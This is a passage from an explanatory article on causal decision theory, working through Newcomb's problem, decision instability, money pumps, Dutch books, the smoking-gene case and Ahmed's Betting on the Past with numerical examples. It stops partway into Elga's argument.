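# Causal decision theory, correlated outcomes and money pumps

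## How causal decision theory treats correlation, and what a money pump is

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice which holds that a person should judge an act by what she can expect it to cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that she should judge the act by how good an outcome she can expect given that she does it. In most decisions the two theories recommend the same act. They can recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, such as a gene she carries or a forecast someone has already made about her. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle of this kind called Newcomb's problem. CDT is now the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

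In many objections to CDT, critics describe bets and trades that a follower of the theory knowingly accepts and that leave her poorer than if she had refused them all. How serious this is for CDT depends on exactly how the theory treats correlation and on what kind of loss she suffers.

### Acts, states and probabilities

A decision problem starts with the acts open to the agent and the states the world might be in. A state fully describes what the agent cannot affect, in enough detail to determine what each act would lead to, or at least the chances of each result. Each pair of an act and a state has an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The agents in most of these cases care only about money and value every dollar equally, so dollars can serve as utilities. Probabilities measure how confident the agent is that each state is the actual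 one.

A state must be something the agent cannot affect. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she'd have more fun not studying, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a state, when studying affects it. Schwarz gives passing a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. If she has a 90% chance of passing with study and 20% without, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Nobody disputes that she should study, because studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it.

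The dispute begins with facts the agent really can't affect. Write K for a state, u(A, K) for the utility of doing act A in state K, P(K) for the agent's probability that K obtains, and P(K | A) for her probability that K obtains given that she does A. Adding up over all the states:

EDT value of A = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Only the probability term differs. Under EDT the agent weights the states afresh for each act she considers, as if she had just learned that she was going to do it. Under CDT she uses the same weights for every act. Her doing A may be excellent evidence for K, but if it does nothing to bring K about, a causalist gives A no credit for it. (Some versions of CDT use the probability that K would obtain if she did A. Since her act makes no difference to K, in ordinary cases the number is the same.)

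### Newcomb's problem

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* uses a small version of the puzzle. A game show contestant may take only one of two boxes, L (for "less") or M (for "more"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and filled the boxes accordingly. The forecasts are 90% reliable whichever box she takes, and nothing she does now changes the contents.

| | Predictor forecast L | Predictor forecast M |
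|---|---|---|
| Take L | $100 | $0 |
| Take M | $110 | $10 |

Given that she takes L, the forecast was probably L, so the EDT value of L is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Given that she takes M, the forecast was probably M, so the EDT value of M is 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. An evidentialist therefore takes L.

Let p be her probability that the predictor forecast L. The CDT value of L is 100p, and the CDT value of M is 110p + 10(1 − p), which is 100p + 10. So M is better by $10, whatever p is. She doesn't need the probabilities to see that M is better, because M pays $10 more in each column of the table. An act causally dominates another when it does better in every state. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes respect for causal dominance to be what makes a theory a version of CDT. There are many versions, and they disagree about cases where neither act dominates.

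Schwarz illustrates the causalist's intuition with a friend who has seen inside the boxes and wants the contestant to do well. The friend would advise M whether the boxes were full or nearly empty. The contestant already knows what the advice would be, so the causalist sees no reason not to follow it.

Robert Nozick published the original problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In it, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing", the counterpart of L) or both boxes ("two-boxing", the counterpart of M). The structure is the same as in the choice between L and M, but the stakes are more lopsided. One-boxing has the higher EDT value if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, so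 even a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is accurate enough.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and one-boxers often cite this as an argument against CDT. Weatherson quotes a careful version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue that one-boxing returns more on average and everyone can see that it does, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

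Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out a flaw in the argument when it is put in terms of expected returns. With a 90% reliable predictor, the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But those figures are the EDT values of the two options, and a causalist denies that rational people maximise EDT value. Wells thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose well.

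The standard causalist answer is that one-boxers end up richer because they had more money in front of them to begin with. Wells illustrates this with a game in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and makes a million each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and makes a thousand. Blue is far richer, but has thrown away $1,000 a month for no reason. On this view, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, a one-boxer is in Blue's position, but is lucky in their brain rather than their eye colour. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the best-known version of this reply, that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The predictor had reserved it for irrational people, so it wasn't there when the two-boxers chose.

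The eye-colour game shows that people who choose rationally can end up poorer than people who don't, but it doesn't show that this happens in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist will point out that players know their own eye colour before they choose, so taking one box tells them nothing new, and EDT has them take both boxes too (Wells notes this himself). In Newcomb's problem, the choice is itself evidence about what the box contains. A dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* covers the same dispute. The two-boxer brings up Fred, who could see the million through the glass, took only that box, and ended up richer than the one-boxer, who had seen an empty one. The one-boxer replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and the two-boxer faced the same one.

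Lewis thought the argument ends in a standoff. Causalists would like everyone to agree that a good enough predictor can always make irrational people rich. But suppose a predictor announces that from now on he'll leave a million for whichever choice has the lower EDT value. If people believe him, making that choice becomes strong evidence of a million, which gives it the higher EDT value and so defeats the announcement. An evidentialist can therefore hold that no predictor can openly reward irrationality on that scale, and she can keep treating the missing millions as a sign of error, while the causalist remains unmoved by them.

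A follower of CDT loses no money in Newcomb's problem by itself. In Gallow's version, she starts with nothing and leaves with $10 or $110. She never pays anything, and given what was in the boxes, the other choice would have left her with less. Critics complain that she missed a gain, comparing her with another contestant whose boxes probably held more money.

An actual loss would be harder to defend. We would compare the agent's result with what she would have had if she had refused, facing the same predictor and the same boxes. She can't reply that other people had better options, because refusing was one of her own options.

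### Decisions that won't settle

A follower of CDT can settle on a choice in Newcomb's problem. The surer she is of taking M, the surer she is that L is empty, and M is still $10 better. In other problems, she can't settle this way. The best known is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) works through it step by step. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees overnight to Aleppo. Death finds him there and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo.

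Suppose the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The states are "the book says Damascus" and "the book says Aleppo", and he can't alter the book. If he thinks Damascus more likely, Aleppo has the higher CDT value. But as he saddles the camel, he learns that he is likely to go to Aleppo, and since the predictions are reliable, the book probably says Aleppo. So Damascus is better. But if he's going to stay in Damascus, the book probably says Damascus, which makes Aleppo better again. A choice like this is unstable because leaning towards an option gives the agent evidence that another option is better.

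Gallow has a cheaper version with doors, which makes the numbers easy to follow. The predictor puts $100 behind the white door if he forecast black, and behind the black door if he forecast white, and he is right 80% of the time. Let b be the contestant's probability, while she is still thinking, that she'll end up choosing black. Her probability that the predictor forecast black is then 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), or 0.2 + 0.6b, and that's her probability that the money is behind white. So:

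CDT value of white = 20 + 60b

CDT value of black = 80 − 60b

If she is sure she will choose black, the black door is worth $20 to her and the white door $80. If she is sure she will choose white, the values are reversed. The doors look equally good to her only when b = ½, when each is worth $50.

An option is *ratifiable* if CDT still ranks it best (ties allowed) once the agent is sure of choosing it. In Newcomb's problem M is ratifiable and L isn't, since someone sure of taking L would still do $10 better with M. Neither door is ratifiable, nor is either city. An *equilibrium of deliberation* is a state of decision or indecision that the agent has no reason, by CDT's measure, to leave. Being sure of M is an equilibrium, and so is being evenly split between the doors. Armendt describes how an agent might reach an equilibrium. Whenever one act looks better than the other, she becomes a bit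 more confident that she'll do it, updates her beliefs about the state, and compares the acts again. Under plausible assumptions, the changes in her confidence get smaller until she reaches the point where the acts tie, and she then chooses by breaking the tie.

The split can be uneven. If the black door has a $6 toll, for example, it is worth 74 − 60b, and the balance point moves to b = 0.45.

There can also be more than one equilibrium, as an example in Schwarz's chapter shows. An agent chooses one of three boxes after a practically infallible demon has predicted her choice. The transparent box always holds £100. If the demon predicted red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If she predicted green, red holds £90 and green £70. If she predicted transparent, red and green hold £100 each. Someone sure of taking the transparent box thinks all three are worth £100, so transparent is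 ratifiable. Red and green aren't, since someone sure of red would rather have green, and someone sure of green would rather have either of the others. But for an agent who is two-thirds inclined to red and one-third to green, red and green are each worth £110 and transparent only £100, so she too has no reason to change her inclinations. The CDT formula alone doesn't determine which equilibrium an agent should reach, and several revisions of CDT build on ratifiability or equilibrium to settle this.

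If Death can't foresee how a coin will land, tossing one is a ratifiable option and gives the man an even chance of living. The people who write these examples therefore rule it out. In one variant that Armendt mentions, Death finds out about any man who randomises and goes straight to wherever he is.

CDT's verdict also depends on when the agent calculates. In Andy Egan's example, Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she'll go through with it, but she knows that most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. On her initial beliefs she'd probably hit, so shooting has a positive CDT value. Egan finds that verdict absurd, and it does look bad. Armendt answers that it is only a first step in her deliberation. Once Mary inclines to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion,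 and on those beliefs CDT favours not shooting. Some authors use the label "orthodox CDT" for the view that an agent should act on the beliefs she had before she began deliberating. Schwarz, in a blog post, says he doesn't know of anyone who has defended such a view. That seems fair, so a critic of the view causalists actually hold has to show that an agent loses money by CDT's measure, given her beliefs when she chooses.

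The door game gives a hint of how that could happen. At the balance point each door has a CDT value of $50. But suppose, as Gallow's one-boxer does, that the predictor can foresee even how the contestant breaks the tie. Then she finds the money only 20% of the time and averages $20 a round over many rounds. Her $50 valuation is correct by causalist standards, because it is the expected yield of either door when her uncertainty about where the money is stays fixed. But it's much too high as a forecast of her winnings, and a ticket seller could exploit the difference.

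### Money pumps and Dutch books

The idea of a money pump predates this debate and does not involve predictors. A money pump usually exploits a person whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a university dean in 1955 with three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. You hold A. You prefer A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A because the difference in pay is then big enough to matter. So you pay the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer you C again.

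A money pump is a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, in which she follows her own preferences and pays for something she could have had for free. She must know the offers in advance because losing money to somebody who knows more than she does needn't be a sign of irrationality.

But if you know the dean's whole scheme in advance, you can avoid the loss. Suppose he'll make exactly three offers and, for simplicity, charge a fee only for the last swap. If you hold B when the last offer comes, you'll pay the fee and end up with A minus the fee. Accepting the middle swap, from C to B, therefore leads to A minus the fee, and you'll refuse it because you prefer C. This means that accepting the first swap, from A to C, leaves you with C, which you prefer to A. So you accept the first swap, refuse the second, and leave with C at no charge. This is *sophisticated choice*, which means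 choosing now in light of what you predict you'll choose later, working backwards from the last choice. The victim in the original story is myopic and treats every offer as if it were the only one she'll ever get.

Gustafsson therefore has the dean ask for his money first. You hold A, and he offers to let you keep it for a small fee. If you refuse, he'll offer to swap A for B, and if you refuse that too, he'll offer to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards again, you'd take C at the last offer, since you prefer it to A. At the middle offer you'd therefore be choosing between B and C, and you'd take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between A minus the fee and B. You prefer A to B, so you pay if the fee is small enough that you still prefer A after paying it. The foresight that protected you from the simpler scheme leads you to pay here, although you could have kept A for free by refusing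 every offer.

One can object that you were right to pay, since you couldn't have got A for free given what you would have done later. Gustafsson agrees, but he criticises the preferences, which are the only reason you couldn't. He also distinguishes schemes in which rationality requires the agent to go along at every step from schemes in which it merely allows her to. The distinction matters for CDT because of the many ties involved. If a scheme needs the agent to break a tie in the exploiter's favour, she may break it the other way, and the scheme then fails.

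A *Dutch book*, the betting counterpart of a money pump, is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. She'll pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Her mistake is that her probabilities add up to more than one. A follower of CDT needn't make any such mistake, so critics have to exploit the correlation between her acts and the states instead.

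### What sort of loss, and over how many choices

An agent has an expected loss if her choice loses money on average, even though she may sometimes come out ahead. She has a sure loss if she loses money in every possible case. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example of each. In the first, an agent who follows CDT makes one choice and loses money in expectation. The second extends this scenario into a Dutch book spread out over time, in which the agent is sure to lose money.

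A causalist can dispute the claim that she faces an expected loss. The critic calculates the expectation using P(K | A), the probability of the state given the act, which is the weighting EDT uses. She can reply that she loses on average only if the average is calculated that way. This reply has limited force, because if someone plays the same game many times, her average result will almost certainly be close to the critic's figure, and she can predict this as well as he can. A sure loss is harder for her to dispute because it involves no averaging.

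However, it's hard to inflict a sure loss on a follower of CDT with a single offer. Suppose she is offered a bet that loses money in every state, and she can walk away for free. The bet has a negative CDT value whatever her probabilities are, and walking away has a value of zero, so she walks away. This follows from causal dominance. The protection can fail when the correlation is perfect. A bet can then win in some state and still be certain to lose given that she takes it, because her taking it would prove that the state doesn't obtain. She still counts the winnings in that state when she values the bet. Bets on a past that determines her choice work this way.

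Avoiding dominated acts protects an agent less when she makes two or more choices. She may avoid them at every step and still carry out a sequence of acts that does worse in every state than another sequence available to her.

In decision theory, a *plan* specifies what an agent does at every point of choice in a sequence. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan she would choose in advance agrees with the choices she makes when the time comes. A follower of CDT can easily fail to be consistent in this sense. In the example of boxes L and M, suppose the contestant can act the evening before the predictor studies her, when her conduct can still influence the forecast. Binding herself to take L would probably cause a forecast of L, and has a CDT value of $90. Staying free has a value of only $20, because she will take M in the morning and the predictor will probably foresee it. She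 would therefore pay up to $70 to bind herself, but the next day, once the boxes are filled, she would want to be released.

Causalists have a decent answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of CDT can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, but irrational to one-box once it has. By then, she can no longer influence the forecast. The answer is weaker when she pays to constrain herself or to undo a choice and has not lost influence over anything relevant in the meantime.

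In cases like that, causalists tend to argue that a theory of rationality should assess each choice, because a person can't perform a whole sequence at will and can only make each choice when it comes. On this view, a sequence is rational if the choices in it are. Gallow compares the agent who loses money this way to a village that ruins its common pasture because each villager has good reasons to graze one more sheep. An uncomfortable difference is that the villagers have different interests, while the agent's earlier and later selves want exactly the same thing. Gustafsson also thinks a sequence is irrational only if something in it is, whether a choice or the beliefs and preferences behind it. But he thinks it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free, so when an agent does this, he would look for the irrational part.

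## A gene that causes both smoking and cancer, and agents who think alike

A follower of CDT doesn't always lose money when her act is correlated with a bad outcome. The standard example is a gene that makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them lung cancer. Most people who hear it agree with CDT.

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, by the physicist Cavalcanti (2010), gives a version with numbers. In it, scientists have discovered that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Smokers get it more often only because 20% of them carry a certain gene, compared with 2% of nonsmokers. Nearly everyone with the gene gets lung cancer unless something else kills them first, and hardly anyone without it does. Fred knows all this and is deciding whether to smoke. He enjoys smoking, but he cares far more about not having cancer.

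| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −100 | 0 |

Fred's probability of cancer is 0.2 given that he smokes and 0.02 given that he doesn't. So:

EDT value of smoking = 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19

EDT value of not smoking = 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

On these figures, an evidentialist tells Fred not to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to his utility whether or not he has cancer, so the case against it rests entirely on the probabilities. His probability of cancer is 0.18 higher given that he smokes, and cancer lowers his utility by 100, so the evidential expected utility of smoking is 18 lower because of cancer and only 1 higher because of the pleasure.

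For a causalist, the relevant state is whether Fred has the gene. Let g be Fred's credence that he has it, and suppose for simplicity that carriers always get cancer and other people never do.

CDT value of smoking = −99g + 1(1 − g) = 1 − 100g

CDT value of not smoking = −100g

Smoking is better by 1, whatever g is.

### Screening off

Among carriers of the gene, smokers and nonsmokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among non-carriers. In symbols, with C for cancer, S for smoking and G for the gene, P(C | S, G) = P(C | not S, G) and P(C | S, not G) = P(C | not S, not G). Philosophers say that the gene *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that if you already know whether Fred has the gene, learning that he smokes shouldn't change your estimate of his risk.

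Fred doesn't know whether he has the gene, so he averages over the two possibilities. Under EDT he gives having the gene a weight of 0.2 when he considers smoking and 0.02 when he considers not smoking. Under CDT he gives it the same weight, g, both times, so his risk of cancer is the same for both acts and gives him no reason to prefer either.

Statisticians routinely make the same correction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the case as ordinary confounding, in which a third factor makes two others correlate. An outside intervention that makes someone smoke or not smoke doesn't change their genes. Suppose half the people in a town smoke, so that 11% of the town carries the gene. If the council stopped everyone from smoking, 11% would still get cancer, and the former smokers would have lost something they enjoyed.

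Nobody can build a money pump from this case. Not smoking leaves Fred 1 worse off whether or not he has the gene. The averages of −19 for smokers and −2 for nonsmokers compare different people, though anyone who argues for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem purely from average winnings should count them as a reason not to smoke. If Fred chose again every month, he would gain a little each month he smoked, and his risk of cancer would stay the same because he either has the gene or doesn't. A predictor who makes a new forecast each round is different, because the correlation then holds across one person's repeated choices.

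Fred's choice is also stable. As he becomes sure that he'll smoke, g rises to 0.2, and the CDT value of smoking falls to −19. But the value of not smoking falls to −20, so smoking is ratifiable. His final valuation of −19 also equals the average payoff for smokers, so there is no gap between valuation and average payoff for a ticket seller to exploit, as there was in the game with the black and white doors.

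### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists agree that Fred should smoke, and argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends it. They reason that the gene presumably causes smoking by making him want to smoke. Fred can notice that desire before he decides, and as Terry Horgan put it in 1981, his own desires and past behaviour have already given him the bad news. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, where the tickle is Fred's urge to smoke.

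Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fifth of the people who feel the urge carry the gene, both among those who give in and among those who resist. If Fred feels the urge, his probability of cancer is 0.2 whether or not he smokes, so the EDT value of smoking is −19 and that of not smoking is −20. If he doesn't feel it and his probability is 0.02, the values are −1 and −2. Either way, he should smoke. Not smoking looked better in the original calculation because most nonsmokers don't have the urge, but resisting the urge wouldn't make Fred someone who never had it.

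Ellery Eells developed the idea into a general defence of EDT. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Eells held that a common cause can affect an agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, they screen off her act from the state, and EDT and CDT agree. Eells thought this also held in Newcomb's problem, so that EDT would recommend taking both boxes. EDT would then recommend the same acts as CDT without needing any notion of causation.

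The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several causalist answers. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some people don't know their own desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise those people correctly too. Paul Horwich, a one-boxer, pointed out that someone may know all her beliefs and desires and still not know how they lead to her choices. If she isn't sure that she maximises expected utility, she can still learn something from what she chooses. Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that even this version doesn't make the theories agree in every case, and that where EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason. The complaint about reasons seems right to me in Fred's case, because he may smoke on the grounds that smoking does him no harm, and it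 shouldn't matter whether he noticed an urge first.

The defence also fails when the agent can't observe what links her act to the state. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a way to run Newcomb's problem with present-day means, by sorting people into categories and forecasting from the category alone. A participant who knows her category and its forecast learns nothing about the box's contents from her own choice. But if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants, she may well not know which one she is in. Suppose there are two categories of equal size, with 80% one-boxers in the first and 20% in the second, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first and two-boxing for everyone in the second. He is then right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, so a participant with no other clue to her category gets evidence about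 the box's contents from her own choice.

Horgan conceded that one could similarly rewrite the smoking case so that the gene makes smokers choose to go on smoking when they face this very decision. He found the case implausible, but he accepted that the tickle defence wouldn't cover it, and thought that Fred should then stop smoking even though stopping would prevent nothing. Few causalists would agree. For the more realistic gene, the tickle defence seems to work, but it rescues EDT only by making the two theories agree, and Cavalcanti complains that this dismisses the problem instead of solving it. CDT still has the advantage of getting Fred's case right without assuming anything about how well he knows himself.

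### Two copies and a bookie

Knowing your desires helps less when the correlation comes from how you reason. Two agents with the same design and information will tend to reach the same conclusion, and neither knows what that conclusion is until she reaches it.

Here is an invented example. A bookie visits two copies of an agent in separate rooms. Each copy cares only about her own money. He offers each of them $1 for a signature that lets him take $2 from the other. One copy's results are:

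| | Other copy signs | Other copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −$1 | $1 |
| Refuse | −$2 | $0 |

Signing is better by $1 in each column, and neither copy can influence the other, so under CDT both sign. Each loses $1, and the bookie collects $4 in total and pays out $2.

Under EDT the answer depends on the probability r that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whether this one signs or refuses. The EDT value of signing is 1 − 2r, and that of refusing is −2(1 − r), so refusing is better when r is above 0.75. Two evidentialists who are sure they think alike both refuse and lose nothing.

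This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. In Neal's higher-stakes version, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last moment, each finds that she can cancel it and pay herself $1,000 instead. Because $1,000 is so much less than $1,000,000, EDT favours leaving the payment alone if the chance that they choose alike is above 50.05%. Neal argues that Alice should cancel, since doing so doesn't affect what Sue does.

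He also lists the assumptions behind that verdict, including that neither woman cares about the other and that neither fears reprisals or a bad reputation. These assumptions exclude most people's actual motives, which may be one reason the verdict sounds wrong. If the bookie's two copies cared about each other's money as much as their own, under CDT each would refuse to sign, because her signature gains $1 and costs $2. Neal mentions another possible reason. In experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, some people cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, although they would have acted selfishly if they had known, whatever the other player had done.

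What an agent should do under CDT can also change if she is unsure which copy she is. Neal considers a predictor who simulates a person's thoughts, so she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she wants the real person to do well in either case, she should take one box under CDT, because her choice may cause the forecast. The bookie's offer works similarly if both copies care only about the original's money and each gives herself an even chance of being the original. Her signature then has a ½ chance of gaining the original $1 and a ½ chance of costing the original $2, an expected loss of 50 cents, so she refuses.

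The bookie does profit from selfish copies who know which they are, but a causalist can reply that he has only found an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a loss voluntary when the agent could have walked away losing nothing, and neither copy could, because if the other signs, refusing leaves her $2 down instead of $1. The bookie doesn't even need copies, since any two selfish people who follow CDT would sign. Each copy would pay up to $1 for a binding agreement beforehand that neither would sign, but they have no way to coordinate. Two evidentialists do better, but each has a partner who refuses, and a CDT follower with such a partner would leave with $1.

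### A crowd in place of a predictor

A proposal on the forum LessWrong comes closer to a real money pump. A commenter on the question *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* wanted a way to exploit followers of CDT without a mind-reader. In the commenter's game, each member of a large group of CDT followers picks "Sensible" or "Exceptional". Anyone who picks Sensible gets $1. Then everyone in the majority loses $2, and everyone in the minority gains $2.

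| | Majority picks Sensible | Majority picks Exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Sensible | −$1 | $3 |
| Pick Exceptional | $2 | −$2 |

The commenter expects the agents to act as if they overestimated their chances of evading the majority. However they guess what the majority will do, they'll tend to make the same guess, pick the same option, and lose. If a hundred of them all pick Sensible, the house makes $100.

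However, the house profits only if a large enough majority makes the same choice. If 60 agents pick Sensible and 40 pick Exceptional, it collects $60 and pays out $80. When most agents pick Sensible, the house profits only if more than two-thirds of the group do so, and when most pick Exceptional, only if more than 60% do. The commenter accepts that after enough rounds the agents might drift towards an even split, and that the house would then stop making money.

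The Prisoner's Dilemma reply doesn't fit this game well. Neither pick dominates the other, and the choice is unstable, like the choice between the doors. Let m be an agent's probability that the majority picks Sensible, in a group so large that her own pick doesn't affect the majority. Sensible has a CDT value of 3 − 4m dollars and Exceptional a value of 4m − 2 dollars. Both are worth 50 cents at m = 5/8, and at any other value of m one of them is worth more than that. The commenter gives the agents only two moves, but letting them stay out and get nothing wouldn't protect them, because each would expect to make at least 50 cents by playing. If they then all picked alike, their loss would be voluntary by Oesterheld and Conitzer's test.

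Because the agents are so similar, the majority's pick is in effect a forecast of what any one of them will pick, like a predictor's forecast in other cases. So a causalist's best hope is to deny that the agents must stay so similar. CDT doesn't tell them how to break a tie, and if thousands of them each tossed their own coin, they would split almost evenly and the house would lose nearly 50 cents on each of them.

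## Bets on a past that determines the choice

A coin toss can make an agent's choice independent of another agent's, but not of a past that determines everything she does and how the coin lands. Arif Ahmed used this fact to construct Betting on the Past, a case in which a follower of CDT is certain to lose money.

In Ahmed's draft paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition P.

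| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P is true if yesterday the world was in a state that would cause Suzie to take Bet 2, and false otherwise. She accepts determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. She also thinks she chooses freely, at least in the sense that a decision theory should apply to her choice. If she takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses.

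Nothing Suzie does now affects yesterday, so a causalist treats the truth and falsity of P as states. Let p be her probability that P is true.

CDT value of Bet 1 = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

CDT value of Bet 2 = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 in each column, so it causally dominates Bet 2, and under CDT she takes it. Under EDT she compares a certain loss of $1 from Bet 1 with a certain gain of $1 from Bet 2, and takes Bet 2.

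Her choice of Bet 1 is also stable. As she becomes sure she'll take it, p falls to zero, and the values of the two bets fall to −$1 and −$10. So she takes Bet 1 knowing it will cost her a dollar, because she thinks Bet 2 would have cost her ten.

### Outcomes that can't happen

Suzie can be sure that she'll neither win $10 nor lose $10. Ahmed argues that a causalist still can't delete those outcomes from the table, because CDT requires her to consider what would happen if she did something she won't in fact do. If she could delete them, CDT would favour Bet 2 as well.

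Suppose Suzie takes Bet 2, and we ask what would have happened if she had taken Bet 1. On Lewis's account, we should imagine a world with the same past until just before her choice, when a small miracle occurs, such as a neuron firing in breach of our laws. P is still true in that world, because it concerns only the distant past and the laws that actually hold. (In the precise version, P is about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC.) So Bet 1 would have paid $10, and this possibility gets some weight as long as Suzie is unsure what she'll do.

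Ahmed finds it obvious that Suzie should take Bet 2, and says that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and pubs, agrees. The causalists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. He points out that, of the possibilities a causalist considers, Bet 1 wins only in those where the laws of nature break. Taking it is like staking $1 at 10 to 1 on a violation of laws that Suzie is certain will hold. He offers this as a way to bring out the intuition, and it can't do much more than that. On Lewis's account, whether the laws hold depends on what she does, so "the laws hold" isn't a state.

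A causalist might answer that someone whose past determines her act has no free choice, so CDT doesn't apply to her. Ahmed responds by weakening the laws so that they no longer determine her act. Suppose some past state has a probability of 20% if she takes the first of two bets and 80% if she takes the second. The first bet pays $3 if that state obtained and costs $1 otherwise. The second pays $1 if it obtained and costs $3 otherwise. The first is better by $2 either way, but it loses 20 cents on average, while the second gains 20 cents. So a causalist who says that CDT doesn't apply to determined agents still faces an expected loss. However, this is only an ordinary Newcomb problem with small stakes, and causalists already have a reply to those.

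### A compulsory charge

Betting on the Past also has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Bet 2 amounts to taking only an opaque box, which holds $11 if P is true and nothing otherwise. Bet 1 amounts to taking both that box and a transparent box containing $9. Suzie pays $10 whichever bet she takes. She is a two-boxer and always finds the opaque box empty, so she collects $9 and loses $1 overall.

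Ahmed remarks that a bookie could make as much money as he liked by repeating the game, but this would work only with someone who isn't allowed to leave. The game isn't a money pump, because Suzie makes one forced choice between two bets and has no trade to refuse. Suppose she could turn down both bets at no cost. P is false if she refuses, just as it is if she takes Bet 1. Once she is sure she will take Bet 1, she values it at −$1 and refusing at $0, so she changes her mind and refuses. Refusing is the only ratifiable option.

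*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) describes an offer that is harder to escape. Simone may bet on a proposition about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that it is true, but she also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she won't bet. So if she bets, she is certain to lose $10, while refusing is free. But on her initial beliefs, betting has a CDT value of about $9,900.

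Deliberation protects her only partly. The more she inclines to bet, the less likely she thinks the proposition is. Suppose, for simplicity, that she is sure to bet if it is false. Then betting and refusing tie when her probability for the proposition is 1 in 1,001. CDT allows her to refuse at that point, so an exploiter needs her to choose the bet, but she is almost certain that she will.

### A second bet, on the laws

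A causalist could accept Suzie's loss as a consequence of two-boxing. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, makes that response harder by adding a bet on the laws of nature, which he also adapts from Ahmed. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws, without exceptions. The agent thinks D is more likely than not. She raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her.

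In Elga's other problem, the agent has the same beliefs and the same two acts but wants different things. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets M if H is true, whatever she does, and a further T if she keeps her hand down. If M is a million and T a thousand, this is Newcomb's problem, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

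Elga proves that three assumptions, each attractive to a causalist, can't all be true:

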